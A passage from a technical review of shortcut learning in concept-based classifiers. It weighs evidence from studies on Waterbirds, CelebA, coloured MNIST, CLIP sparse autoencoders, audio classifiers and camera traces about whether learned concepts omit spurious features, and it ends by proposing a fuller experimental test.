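Suppression can also mislead if the removed direction mixes the shortcut with the core feature. In the example with two coordinates, removing the probe's direction changes the bird coordinate of a waterbird from 1 to 0.4 on water and to 1.6 on land. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore does not prove that the classifier used the shortcut, as Kumar and colleagues point out. A useful control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

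### Background concepts in a trained classifier

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, applied all of these tests except probing. They trained networks with class labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and a ten-digit version of coloured MNIST, with the shortcut correlated with the class at 0.95 in the training data. They then fixed the networks and, for each class, took held-out images that the network had assigned to it, cut them into patches, and recorded the activations just before the output layer. Without shortcut annotations, they used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate these activations as sums of ten concepts for Waterbirds and CelebA, and eight for coloured MNIST.

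On Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues counted a concept as background if at least 85% of the pixels in its top patches were background. They reliably found such a concept, and the result varied little between runs. The best settings were patches about 50 pixels wide and at least ten concepts. Labels generated for the top patches by an image-labelling model included "bamboo" for the landbird class and "wave" and "sea" for the waterbird class.

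Other background concepts appeared less consistently. A concept for autumn leaves appeared in about half the runs and sometimes included a bird's wing with a leaf-like pattern. Another, for coastlines, appeared in about a fifth of the runs and often responded to the boundary between a bird and the sea.

These concepts do not leave out the shortcut, since a bottleneck built from them would have water and vegetation as inputs. But they come from a classifier trained on labels for which the background was a shortcut, and this training rewarded it for representing the background. The result therefore does not show which concepts a model would learn without labels.

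### Classifiers trained without the shortcut

Vitry and colleagues also trained coloured MNIST classifiers on data in which colour was unrelated to the digit. The concepts from these networks were only weakly aligned with colour, and even their statistically significant correlations with the colour annotations averaged between 0.03 and 0.05. In the networks trained on data in which colour was correlated with the digit, the concept closest to the colour direction had an average similarity to it of at least 0.6 for every combination of patch size and number of concepts.

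This comes close to leaving colour out. It fits the argument that concepts which reconstruct a network's activations leave out a feature only if the network has already left it out, since the class labels here gave the network no reason to use colour. However, someone who has such data does not need concepts to protect the classifier from that shortcut. The concepts were also tested only one at a time, so a probe might still be able to predict colour from several of them together.

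In the correlated data, the digit nine was usually grey, but Vitry and colleagues could not identify a concept for the grey shortcut in any run. They suggest that the network treated a grey nine as the default. If so, it could detect grey from the absence of the other nine colours, and the concepts would contain the shortcut even though none of them specifically represented it.

### Finding the shortcut from the classifier's mistakes

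Vitry and colleagues identify shortcut concepts without group labels by examining how the activations would have to change to correct a mistake. Suppose the network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. If the easiest way to correct the prediction is to add "sea" to the activations, the network probably relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds. For a landbird on water that the network classifies as a waterbird, the correction should remove "sea".

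For each misclassified image with activations *a*, they take one step that reduces the loss *L*:

*a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*(*a*),

where *d* is the size of the step. They set any negative values to zero and recompute the concepts. For each class and concept, they then calculate

*S* = ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂).

*E*₁ is the increase in how often the concept is active among images of the class that the network missed. *E*₂ is the decrease among images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. If the step adds "sea" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is 0.65.

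On Waterbirds, the top patches of concepts with scores above 0.55 were on average more than 80% background. Vitry and colleagues used 0.55 as their threshold on all three datasets. Computing the score requires class labels, enough mistakes, and images that contain the shortcut. Vitry and colleagues say their held-out Waterbirds images have the same correlation as the training set, but the standard validation set is balanced. If they used that set, they had many more informative mistakes than an ordinary skewed sample would have given them.

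A core concept can also get a high score. If the network misses a waterbird because its feet are hidden, the correction may add "webbed feet". In the coloured MNIST networks trained without the shortcut, an average of between 1.4 and 2.1 concepts per network exceeded the threshold, although none of them was closely related to colour. A high score therefore marks a concept as a candidate for inspection.

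On Waterbirds, the concepts above the threshold did correspond to the background. Their average correlation with the background annotations was 0.39 in the test set, compared with 0.15 for the other concept-attribute pairs. These averages include only statistically significant correlations, which made up 98% of the pairs in the first group and 79% in the second.

The second pair of figures matters for omission. Bird type and background are uncorrelated in the Waterbirds test set, so a concept that contained only the bird would not be correlated with the background. Most of the remaining concepts evidently contained some information about the background, although the large test set makes even weak correlations statistically significant. Deleting only the most obvious background concepts would not make the rest satisfy omission.

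### What happened when the researchers suppressed the concepts

Vitry and colleagues next removed every concept with a score above 0.55 from the activations, rescaled what remained to the original length, and passed it to the unchanged output layer. For comparison, they also tried removing the same number of random concepts. The coloured MNIST results in the table are for held-out images with the same correlation as the training data.

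| Dataset | Concepts removed | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| | High-scoring | 86.4% | 63.8% |
| | Random | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | None | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| | High-scoring | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| | Random | 94.1% | 45.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | None | 76.7% | 31.2% |
| | High-scoring | 76.4% | 23.0% |
| | Random | 72.2% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the classifier relied on the concepts the score had identified. Removing them raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points, while removing random concepts lowered it slightly. The resulting 63.8% is still far below the 91.4% for group DRO and 92.9% for refitting the last layer that the same paper lists. Those methods, however, used a larger network and group labels.

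The random control is less informative on CelebA because its worst-group accuracy varied by ±17.9 points, and the 53.8% from removing the high-scoring concepts is well within that range. The average improvement of 10.4 points may still be real, but the control does not show that it depended on choosing those particular concepts.

On coloured MNIST, removing the concepts made results worse, even though they correlated with colour about as strongly as the Waterbirds concepts did with the background. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape were entangled, so that removing one also removed part of the other. Concepts may therefore contain the shortcut even when removing them does not improve results for the worst group.

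### Gender without a gender concept

In CelebA, no learned concept specifically represented the shortcut, gender. The high-scoring concepts had an average correlation of 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for other pairs, and no concept exceeded 0.4. Even these figures may overstate the connection. Blond hair is much rarer among the men in CelebA than among the women, so a perfect concept for blond hair would correlate with gender at about 0.3.

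The top patches show more clearly what the concepts contained. Different concepts responded to long hair, lips and facial hair, eye make-up, foreheads and hairlines, or the colour of the background. Each may contain some information about gender without representing it. Vitry and colleagues conclude that gender is too spread out across the face for a patch-based method to represent it as a single concept.

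Concepts that each predict gender weakly can predict it well together. Suppose men and women are equally common, and each of five yes-or-no concepts has a correlation of 0.3 with gender. Each concept then predicts gender correctly 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right about 76% of the time, and a majority vote of nine such concepts is right about 83% of the time. A classifier could combine the concepts in the same way. Testing each concept separately would show that CelebA fails coverage, but it would provide little evidence about omission. To test omission, researchers would need to train and test a probe on all the concepts together, using images in which hair colour and gender are unrelated.

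### Concepts from encoders trained for other purposes

An encoder that never learned from the Waterbirds labels is a better test of whether the background appears only because it predicts those labels. Several studies use CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's activations, using Waterbirds or CelebA images for some of the autoencoders. The resulting concepts included land backgrounds, water backgrounds and blond hair. Suppressing selected concepts improved performance on both datasets.

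Their CelebA task was to recognise gender, with blond hair as the feature to suppress. The usual CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the feature to suppress. The concept for blond hair would therefore be needed in one task and unwanted in the other, as with the bird and the habitat.

Two other ways of extracting concepts from CLIP give similar results. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image representations into concepts and uses text descriptions to identify the ones that represent the background. Removing them improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) extracts concepts from CLIP's weights, without using images. Suppressing those related to the background improved both overall and worst-group accuracy.

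These results are more direct evidence against omission than those from a Waterbirds classifier, because the concepts contained the background even though the encoder had never learned from the biased labels. However, CLIP was supervised by captions, which often mention where a photograph was taken, so representing scenery helps it match images to captions. The improvements also show only that the researchers found some background concepts, not how much background information the other concepts contained.

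### Recurring concepts in audio classifiers

Audio has no background masks, and a list of concepts is useful only if people can tell what the concepts are. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) tested whether language models could name the sounds a classifier relied on.

They chose five target sounds and paired each with another sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they built two datasets with 500 clips per class. Every clip of the target sound also contained the paired sound in one dataset, and none did in the other. The clips of the remaining classes were the same in both. They trained one classifier on each of the ten datasets.

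To find the parts of a clip that mattered, they divided it into 0.1-second segments and masked different combinations. They kept only the most important 10% of the clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a language model summarised the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five concepts. They kept a concept only if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

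The table shows the classifiers trained with the companion sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips recognised and the share of other clips rejected.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Concept found for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
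| Liquid and female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Recall dropped significantly without the companion for the first four pairs, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these classifiers had learned a shortcut. Their method identified three of these four shortcuts. The dog classifier showed no sign of relying on the clock, and the method did not identify a shortcut there. None of the companion sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them.

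The wind example shows how a shortcut can disappear from a list of named concepts. The classifier depended heavily on wind, but the shared description was only "continuous sound". One of the six audio-language models did identify wind, but the requirement that three models agree excluded its answer. Someone who searched the list for "wind" would have wrongly concluded that the shortcut was absent.

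The method can also find sounds that nobody planned to test. For applause without laughter, its output was "crowd noise", and 21 of the 30 clips had annotations for crowds. Crowd noise could be another shortcut or part of how applause sounds, and a person has to decide which.

These concepts describe what a classifier trained on labels used. Like the Waterbirds concepts from matrix factorisation, they are evidence about whether a learned shortcut can be detected, but they do not show what a learner without labels would leave out.

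### Camera traces: present or used?

Some shortcuts are nearly invisible, such as the faint patterns that cameras and image-processing software leave in the pixels. These patterns depend on the lens settings, the resizing method or the strength of JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether image encoders represent these patterns and whether the patterns affect how the encoders recognise objects.

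They tested separately whether the processing settings were present in the representation and whether they affected classification. To test for presence, they trained linear probes to predict the settings. They assigned the settings to ImageNet images at random, so the probes could not infer them from the object, as they could on correlated data. To test for an effect, they classified each image by its most similar neighbours. In one condition, the image shared its settings with images of its own class, and in the other with images of different classes. The difference in accuracy measures how much the settings interfere with recognising the object.

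In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues gave each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They varied the proportion of images that had their class's settings and trained a network on each version. With no correlation, probes predicted the settings only about as well as chance. As the correlation grew, the probes became more accurate and the settings interfered more with the network. The network also became more sensitive to other traces, such as resizing and the make of the camera, although the researchers had not added correlations for these.

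They repeated the experiment with captions in place of class labels. From a large collection of web images, they made three sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between caption topic and camera settings was 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the set with the strongest association consistently produced the most distraction, but the probe results were less clear. In this experiment, the amount of information a probe could extract did not reliably indicate how much that information mattered.

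A network trained on ordinary ImageNet images also shows the difference between a shortcut being present and being used. Stojnić and colleagues tried training with stronger augmentations, adding a layer that makes the settings harder to predict, and doing both.

| Version of the network | Probe accuracy for JPEG settings | Distraction by JPEG settings | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 78.2% |
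| Stronger augmentations | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 76.5% |

There were six possible settings, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. With both changes, the settings hardly affected recognition any more, but a linear probe could still predict them better than chance, so the representation does not satisfy even the linear form of omission. A new classifier trained on correlated data could start using the remaining traces of the settings again.

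How easily the traces can be read also depends on the layer. In the standard network, they are easiest to read around the middle layers and harder in deeper ones, but in a network trained with a strong correlation, they remain easy to read through the final layers. A concept learner applied to a middle layer may therefore find a shortcut that the final layers largely discard.

The DINO family of self-supervised encoders, which are trained without labels, was less sensitive to camera traces than encoders trained with labels or captions, but did not ignore them entirely. Stojnić and colleagues explain that these traces can help an encoder recognise two altered copies of the same photograph, so self-supervised training can itself encourage an encoder to keep them. A person looking at a concept's top patches would probably not notice such a trace.

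### Testing with few labelled images

Every test except visual inspection of the patches requires some knowledge of where the shortcut is. Delzer and Bender examined what happens when labels for the shortcut are scarce. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. They were comparing methods for correcting classifiers, but scarce labels also limit tests of concepts.

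With so few images, a probe can memorise the answers. A linear classifier on 512 activations, a typical number for a small network, can separate almost any 16 images perfectly, whatever their labels. Only its accuracy on images it wasn't trained on is informative, and accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with 100 balanced test images, a probe that is only guessing will often score between 40% and 60%, so a small leak could go unnoticed.

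Trying many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 models each have a true accuracy of 40% on a minority group. If their results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both validation images right. Delzer and Bender found that validation results were misleading. In one CelebA experiment, the layer that removed the shortcut best on the validation images was not the one that did so best on the test images. Someone who chose among many concept learners by their probe results could likewise pick one that seemed to omit the shortcut only by luck.

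Labels inferred by an algorithm are not a reliable substitute. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction. It worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. In a CelebA task where the shortcut was a watermark of varying strength, SpRAy assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the group with a strong watermark, but only six belonged there. A concept that tracked the watermark perfectly would agree with 20% of those labels, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it represented something else.

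For recognising blond hair, SpRAy gave no usable gender labels. Its clusters often reflected background colour, which may have become correlated with hair colour when the researchers selected the 1,000 images. Vitry and colleagues also found a concept for background colour in their CelebA classifier. Tests that look only for gender would miss a shortcut based on background colour, even with many gender labels.

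## Classifiers that predict from concepts alone

If the concept values in a bottleneck omit the background, its classifier should recognise waterbirds equally well on water and on land, and the same holds for landbirds. A gap in accuracy between the two backgrounds for either class is therefore evidence that the concepts contain information about the background. Low accuracy on both backgrounds suggests that the concepts contain too little information about the bird.

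### When labelled concepts help

The earliest results, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), were encouraging. In one experiment, each bird species appeared on one kind of background in training, such as a forest path, and on another in testing, such as a coffee shop. A bottleneck with human-labelled concepts did better than a standard network. The paper's explanation is that many species share each concept, so a concept such as a curved beak occurs on many backgrounds even if each species appears on only one kind. It also stresses that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts.

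*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern for bird photographs with coloured backgrounds. Concept models were sometimes less accurate than a standard network when the colours matched the species as they had in training, but more accurate when that correlation weakened.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports the opposite for handwritten digits. The models had to tell odd digits from even ones. All odd digits were green in training, and the colours were reversed in testing. Every bottleneck model tested failed, including the one the paper proposes. Replacing that model's predicted digit with the correct one raised its accuracy to about 90%, so most of its errors came from predicting the digit wrongly.

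Whether the classes share concepts may explain why the results differ. Each digit is either odd or even, so a "three" always has the colour of its class, and a unit trained to detect threes can use that colour. Waterbirds is more like the digits than the 2020 experiment, because webbed feet occur mainly on waterbirds, 95% of which are on water. A "webbed feet" concept is therefore almost as strongly correlated with water as the class label is.

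### A bottleneck that works on regions

In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) compared several bottlenecks on Waterbirds and Pawrious, a dataset they made with a variant of the Spawrious image generator. Pawrious has two classes, companion dogs and working dogs. In training, 90% of the companion dogs are on snow and 90% of the working dogs are in a jungle.

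Their own model, SEG-MIL-CBM, first divides each image into regions and then works out the concepts in each.

1. CLIP compares the image with a list of named concepts and keeps the closest matches.
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts text descriptions, draws boxes around these concepts, and a segmentation model called SAM traces the outlines. The method discards very small and very large regions and merges those that overlap heavily.
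3. A network computes a vector of concept values *z*ᵢ for each region *i*.
4. A linear classifier gives the region a score for each class *y*, *g*ᵢᵧ = *w*ᵧ·*z*ᵢ + *b*ᵧ. A second network assigns the region a share of attention αᵢᵧ, and the shares for each class add up to one. The image's score for the class is Σᵢ αᵢᵧ*g*ᵢᵧ.

Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty when a region's concept values differ from CLIP's. If the bird and the lake are in separate regions, the model can give the lake little attention. However, the lake predicts the label in the training images, so neither term favours the bird over the lake.

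| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, average | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 75.6% |
| Label-free CBM (whole image) | 81.8% | 54.6% | 94.7% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM (whole image) | 80.6% | 57.9% | 91.2% | 19.3% |
| SALF-CBM (concept maps) | 78.9% | 65.1% | – | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM (regions) | 85.7% | 72.0% | 97.7% | 87.4% |
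| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 96.0% | 86.0% | 90.8% | 86.7% |

The two bottlenecks that describe the whole image at once did worse than ordinary training on the worst group in both datasets. Their concepts can include snow, jungle or water, and the final classifier can use them. Predicting from concepts does not by itself prevent shortcuts.

The region-based model did best among the bottleneck models. On Pawrious, it beat ordinary training by about 12 points and matched group DRO without using group labels in its training objective. Its advantage over ordinary training on Waterbirds is doubtful, since other researchers have reached up to 85.5% with better-tuned ordinary training.

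### What the average accuracy hides

The average accuracies for Waterbirds can't be used to compare the bottlenecks with ordinary training, because they weight the four groups of images differently. The 97.3% for ordinary training weights each group by its share of the training set, where most birds are on the matching background. It would be about 87% if every test image counted equally, because half the test birds of each class are on the other background. Eisenberg and colleagues report an average for their own model that matches its group accuracies only if every test image counts equally. With the training weights, that model would average about 95%.

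The other three bottlenecks average between 79% and 82%, which is low even if they too use the stricter measure. This could mean that their concepts contain too little information about the birds, that the classifier relies on the background, or both. Accuracies for all four groups would help to separate these explanations. Eisenberg and colleagues report them for their own model in a test on 1,000 images. They compared the model's normal input with two edited versions of each image, one with only the pixels inside the model's regions and one with only the pixels outside them.

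| Input | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| Inside the regions only | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Outside the regions only | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

(The table assumes the usual order of the Waterbirds groups, which fits the reported averages.)

With the normal input, the model's accuracy is 27 points higher for landbirds on land than on water, and 21 points higher for waterbirds on water than on land, so the background still influences its predictions. Removing everything outside the regions reduces these gaps to 11 and 5 points. Some background may remain inside the regions, since the method looks for any concept on its list, not only birds.

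The same test suggests that the model's information about the birds is incomplete. Without the surroundings, its accuracy is between 78% and 89%. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network reached 93.7% on its worst group when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. The comparison is rough because they used the birds' true outlines, whereas the regions SEG-MIL-CBM selects can miss part of a bird.

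Given only the surroundings, the model correctly classifies 30.3% of landbirds on water, its worst group. It answers "waterbird" for 97% of the water backgrounds behind waterbirds and 70% of those behind landbirds. These rates would be equal if the images contained no trace of the bird. The model can probably still infer the type of bird from the shape of the removed area or from parts of the bird outside it.

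### Which parts of the model matter

Eisenberg and colleagues removed or changed parts of the model and retrained each version three times. These experiments used a different image encoder from the main comparison, and the full model reached 71.3% on the worst group.

Treating the whole image as one region gave 68.7% accuracy, 2.6 points below the full model. This difference is small, since each version's results varied by more than a point between runs. The whole-image version also beat the other three bottlenecks, so much of the full model's lead over them may come from the encoder or the training rather than the regions. Keeping the regions but giving them all equal attention lowered accuracy to 66.5%, so dividing the image helps only if the model can also give some regions more attention than others.

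Removing the penalty that ties the concept values to CLIP's gave 72.0%. Without the penalty, the units no longer have to represent the concepts they are named after, so they become an ordinary hidden layer. The model's resistance to the shortcut therefore does not seem to depend on meaningful concepts.

The main model computes attention shares from the encoder's features for each region, not from the concept values, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the concepts. Eisenberg and colleagues tested another variant that computes attention from the concept values instead. Its accuracy was 72.2%, so the bypass was evidently not responsible for the result.

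The models in the comparison also differ in ways unrelated to how they use concepts. Eisenberg and colleagues took some results from earlier papers, ran the official code for others, and reimplemented SALF-CBM because its full training code was not public. They trained their own encoder for a few epochs on the biased images before extracting features, and used group labels on the Waterbirds validation images to select a model. More importantly for the omission assumption, the concepts come from a list of words, so the comparison shows how bottlenecks can fail but doesn't test concepts that an algorithm discovers from images.

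### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept values carry information beyond what their names indicate. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, distinguish two forms. In concept-task leakage, the values encode something missing from the model's list of concepts, as when "webbed feet" responds to water and the list has no concept for water. In interconcept leakage, one concept's value carries information about another concept. If the list includes "lake", the "webbed feet" value may still reveal the lake after someone deletes "lake" from the list.

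Bénard and colleagues warn that using many concepts makes leakage more likely. They cite a post-hoc bottleneck that used about 500 nonzero weights to separate the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or about 50 concepts per class. They also blame leakage on linear final layers. When the true relation between concepts and classes is not linear, a linear layer can make up for its errors by combining correlated but irrelevant concepts.

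*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much leakage contributes to accuracy. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and is the source of the birds in Waterbirds. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species from the human concept annotations of each image, without the image itself. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used bottlenecks exceed 70%. Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the annotations are noisy and an image can show finer degrees of a property than a yes-or-no label. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the bottlenecks use much more than the named concepts.

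One cause is how researchers usually label the concepts. They give every image of a species the same 112 values, including those for parts that the photograph does not show. These labels agree with the annotations of individual images for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A network can get all 112 right by recognising the species from any cue and learning its values. Similarly, if every waterbird in the Waterbirds dataset had the label "webbed feet" and no landbird did, a unit that detected water would match that label in 95% of the training images.

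Rounding the concept values to yes or no does not solve this. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a list of yes-or-no values can still identify the species. The unit that detects water would also still be wrong for waterbirds on land.

Restricting the image area used to compute a concept has a larger effect. Saralajew and colleagues replaced a standard encoder, which can combine evidence from most of the image, with one that computes each feature from a small patch. A probe's accuracy at predicting species from the concept values fell from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy achievable from the human annotations. Training the concepts together with the species labels raised the probe's accuracy again and made the concepts less accurate.

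Restricting an encoder to small patches still did not ensure that a concept responded to the right thing. With the usual labels, scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. In another model, the Concept Embedding Model, the scores barely changed when Saralajew and colleagues covered the part of the bird that should have determined them. An encoder restricted to patches could also use a patch of water as evidence for "webbed feet".

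Some remedies for leakage weaken the protection against shortcuts. Sinha and Zhang describe models with a side channel, which lets the final classifier use the image as well as the concepts. The concept values then don't have to store as much extra information. But the prediction no longer depends on the concepts alone, so the shortcut can influence it through the side channel.

Concepts discovered without labels have no names at first, so leakage in this sense begins only when someone names them. Whether the concepts leave out a shortcut, however, does not depend on their names. A unit that responds to both gulls and the sea contains the shortcut even if someone names it "gull".

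### Concepts from dashboard cameras

Self-explaining networks learn their concepts along with the task, using class labels but no concept labels. They compute

*f*(*x*) = θ(*x*)ᵀ*c*(*x*),

where *c*(*x*) contains the concept values and θ(*x*) the weight of each concept for this particular image. Because the weights also depend on the image, this is not a strict bottleneck. In an extreme case, a single concept could always equal 1, and θ(*x*) could be an unrestricted classifier that used only the background. The concept would omit the shortcut completely, but the prediction would rely on nothing else. A penalty on abrupt changes in the weights makes this harder without ruling it out.

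Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, applied such networks to dashboard camera images to recognise which of four actions was possible: driving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. Sinha and Zhang cite this work as an example of background features dominating the concepts. Sawada and Nakamura make the more limited claim that the concepts of an earlier self-explaining network were hard to interpret in complex scenes, and illustrate this with heatmaps.

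Sawada and Nakamura's improved version, C-SENN, learned 21 concepts from 16,802 training images. One loss made the concept values similar for images with the same action label, and another discouraged concepts from duplicating each other. For both losses, they made a copy of each image and replaced everything outside the detected objects with white noise. Training pushed the concept values to match between the original and the copy, which favors concepts that don't depend on the surroundings.

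This resembles the augmentations that von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed, except that here a detector determines what the copies share, and it learned from objects that people had labelled. Such a detector could preserve the bird and erase the lake in Waterbirds, but in UrbanCars it could preserve both the car and the object beside it, which is a shortcut.

C-SENN's heatmaps were more focused, and one of its concepts responded to a traffic signal. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.618. The earlier self-explaining network scored 0.539, a bottleneck with human-labelled concepts 0.610, and a network without concepts 0.367. The test images were ordinary ones, in which any shortcuts probably work as they did in training, so these scores cannot show whether C-SENN relied less on shortcuts.

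### Discovering concepts first and naming them later

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the assumption directly in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of images from CC3M, a general collection of web images. The autoencoder learned 8,192 concepts without class labels or any information about the later task. Rao and colleagues then named each concept after the closest match among 20,000 common English words.

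For Waterbirds, the concepts were kept fixed and only a linear classifier was trained on top of them, limited to five concepts per class. The training set was a version of the dataset in which every bird is on its matching background, and the classifier was tested on all four combinations of bird type and background.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% |
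| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% |

Changing the background lowers accuracy by 27 points for landbirds and 36 points for waterbirds. The classifier receives only concept values, so they must contain information about the background. The selected concepts confirm this. They were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic" for landbirds, and "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" for waterbirds. Rao and colleagues classified half of the ten as unrelated to birds.

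This version of Waterbirds is especially hard because the training labels match the background as well as they match the bird. But that affects only how the classifier chooses among the concepts, since the autoencoder had already learned "forest" and "beach" before it was used on Waterbirds.

The results do not show whether the bottleneck helped or harmed the classifier, because Rao and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's representations. Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 46.4% for ordinary training on a similar version of the dataset, below 57.5%. However, their network learned from the biased images, while Rao and colleagues kept CLIP fixed, and that difference alone could explain the gap.

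Rao and colleagues also used the same concepts to classify scenes in Places365, part of the collection that supplied the Waterbirds backgrounds. Accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 53.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own representations. On ImageNet, where the task is mostly to recognise objects, accuracy was 72.9% with the concepts and 73.3% with CLIP's representations. The concepts therefore left out little that a linear classifier could use, for both objects and scenery.

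This is expected of concepts trained to reconstruct a representation, and concepts good enough to identify the habitat must include the background.

The concepts may also be insufficient for classification. Rao and colleagues found that the concepts discovered from CC3M were relatively coarse and did not include fine details such as the body parts of birds. "Gull" and "ducks" cover only some kinds of waterbird, and a limit of five concepts leaves little room for the others. Rao and colleagues also expect the discovered concepts to inherit correlations from CLIP. For example, the concept "plane" was active for a picture of an airport terminal.

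### Adding objects to the whole image

Separating a bird from its background before computing the concepts may let the classifier use one without the other. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) uses a pretrained detector to find objects, crops each one, and computes concept values for every crop and for the whole image. It then combines all the values, for instance by adding them or taking the largest.

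The whole-image values can bring the background back. If the "lake" value is 0.1 for a crop of a duck and 0.9 for the whole photograph, taking the largest value passes 0.9 to the classifier. Crops are also rectangular, so the duck's crop still includes some of the lake. The experiments report accuracy or average precision on datasets such as COCO and SUN397. These metrics measure overall performance but don't show whether the model depends on scenery.

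Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning*, ask more directly whether separating perception from reasoning prevents shortcuts. Their model finds objects with slots, predicts properties such as shape and colour, and passes these to a fixed logical solver. On CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes in which misleading properties accompany the classes during training, they report accuracy competitive with models trained end to end. However, 1% to 15% of the training images have concept labels, which tell the model which properties to represent, and unsupervised learning lacks this information.

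### Choosing a few concepts to match another model

A large set of discovered concepts may contain the shortcut even if a smaller selection from it does not. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tries to find a small selection that is enough for a given task. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder's concepts and a teacher, an ordinary classifier trained on the same encoder. It adds concepts to the selection one at a time until a simpler model, the student, predicts nearly as well as the teacher.

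At each step, the method finds the images on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's, and then the patches that matter to the teacher but not to the student. Concepts that are active in those patches become candidates. If *R* is the difference between the teacher's outputs and the best linear fit from the concepts chosen so far, a candidate with activations *c*ⱼ over all images receives the score

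*s*ⱼ = ‖*c*ⱼᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*ⱼ‖,

and the method adds the candidate with the highest score.

If the teacher relied on water to identify waterbirds, this procedure would favour a water concept. The student would disagree with the teacher about waterbirds on land, the method would examine patches that the teacher used, and a concept for water or land would explain much of the difference. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that a bottleneck reproduces its teacher's shortcuts, but suggest that a person could notice them more easily among a small number of concepts. The method selected an average of 145 concepts across six image datasets.

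A teacher that ignored the shortcut might lead to a better selection of concepts. But training such a teacher usually requires group labels or another way to find the shortcut, so the bottleneck would still depend on having one of these. Matching the teacher's answers also does not guarantee that the selected concepts leave out the shortcut, because a concept can respond to the background as well as the bird.

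Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is limited because each concept has only one non-negative value per image. This does little to limit leakage from a shortcut with two values, since one number is enough to tell water from land.

*AnyBottle* came within about two points of its teachers' accuracy on all six image datasets, and exceeded it on one. Stammer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight but does not reveal shortcuts. A classifier that always followed the background would still score about 95% for each class on images that resembled the Waterbirds training set.

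### A more complete test

Rao and colleagues show that one set of discovered concepts includes the background, but CLIP's training on captions may be part of the reason. A stronger test would use an encoder trained without labels or captions, such as one from the DINO family. Researchers would train the concept learner without class labels, then freeze it and the encoder before training the final classifier on the biased Waterbirds images. They would use group labels only to measure the results, not to choose any settings.

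Accuracy in the four groups would not be enough to identify the cause of a failure. Three further measurements on the same encoder would help:

- A classifier trained directly on the encoder's features would show whether the concepts changed anything.
- A classifier trained on the same concepts, but with equally large groups, would test sufficiency. High accuracy in every group would mean that the concepts contain enough information about the birds, even if the classifier trained on biased images had failed.
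- Linear and nonlinear probes for the background, trained and tested on all the concepts together with the groups balanced, would test omission.

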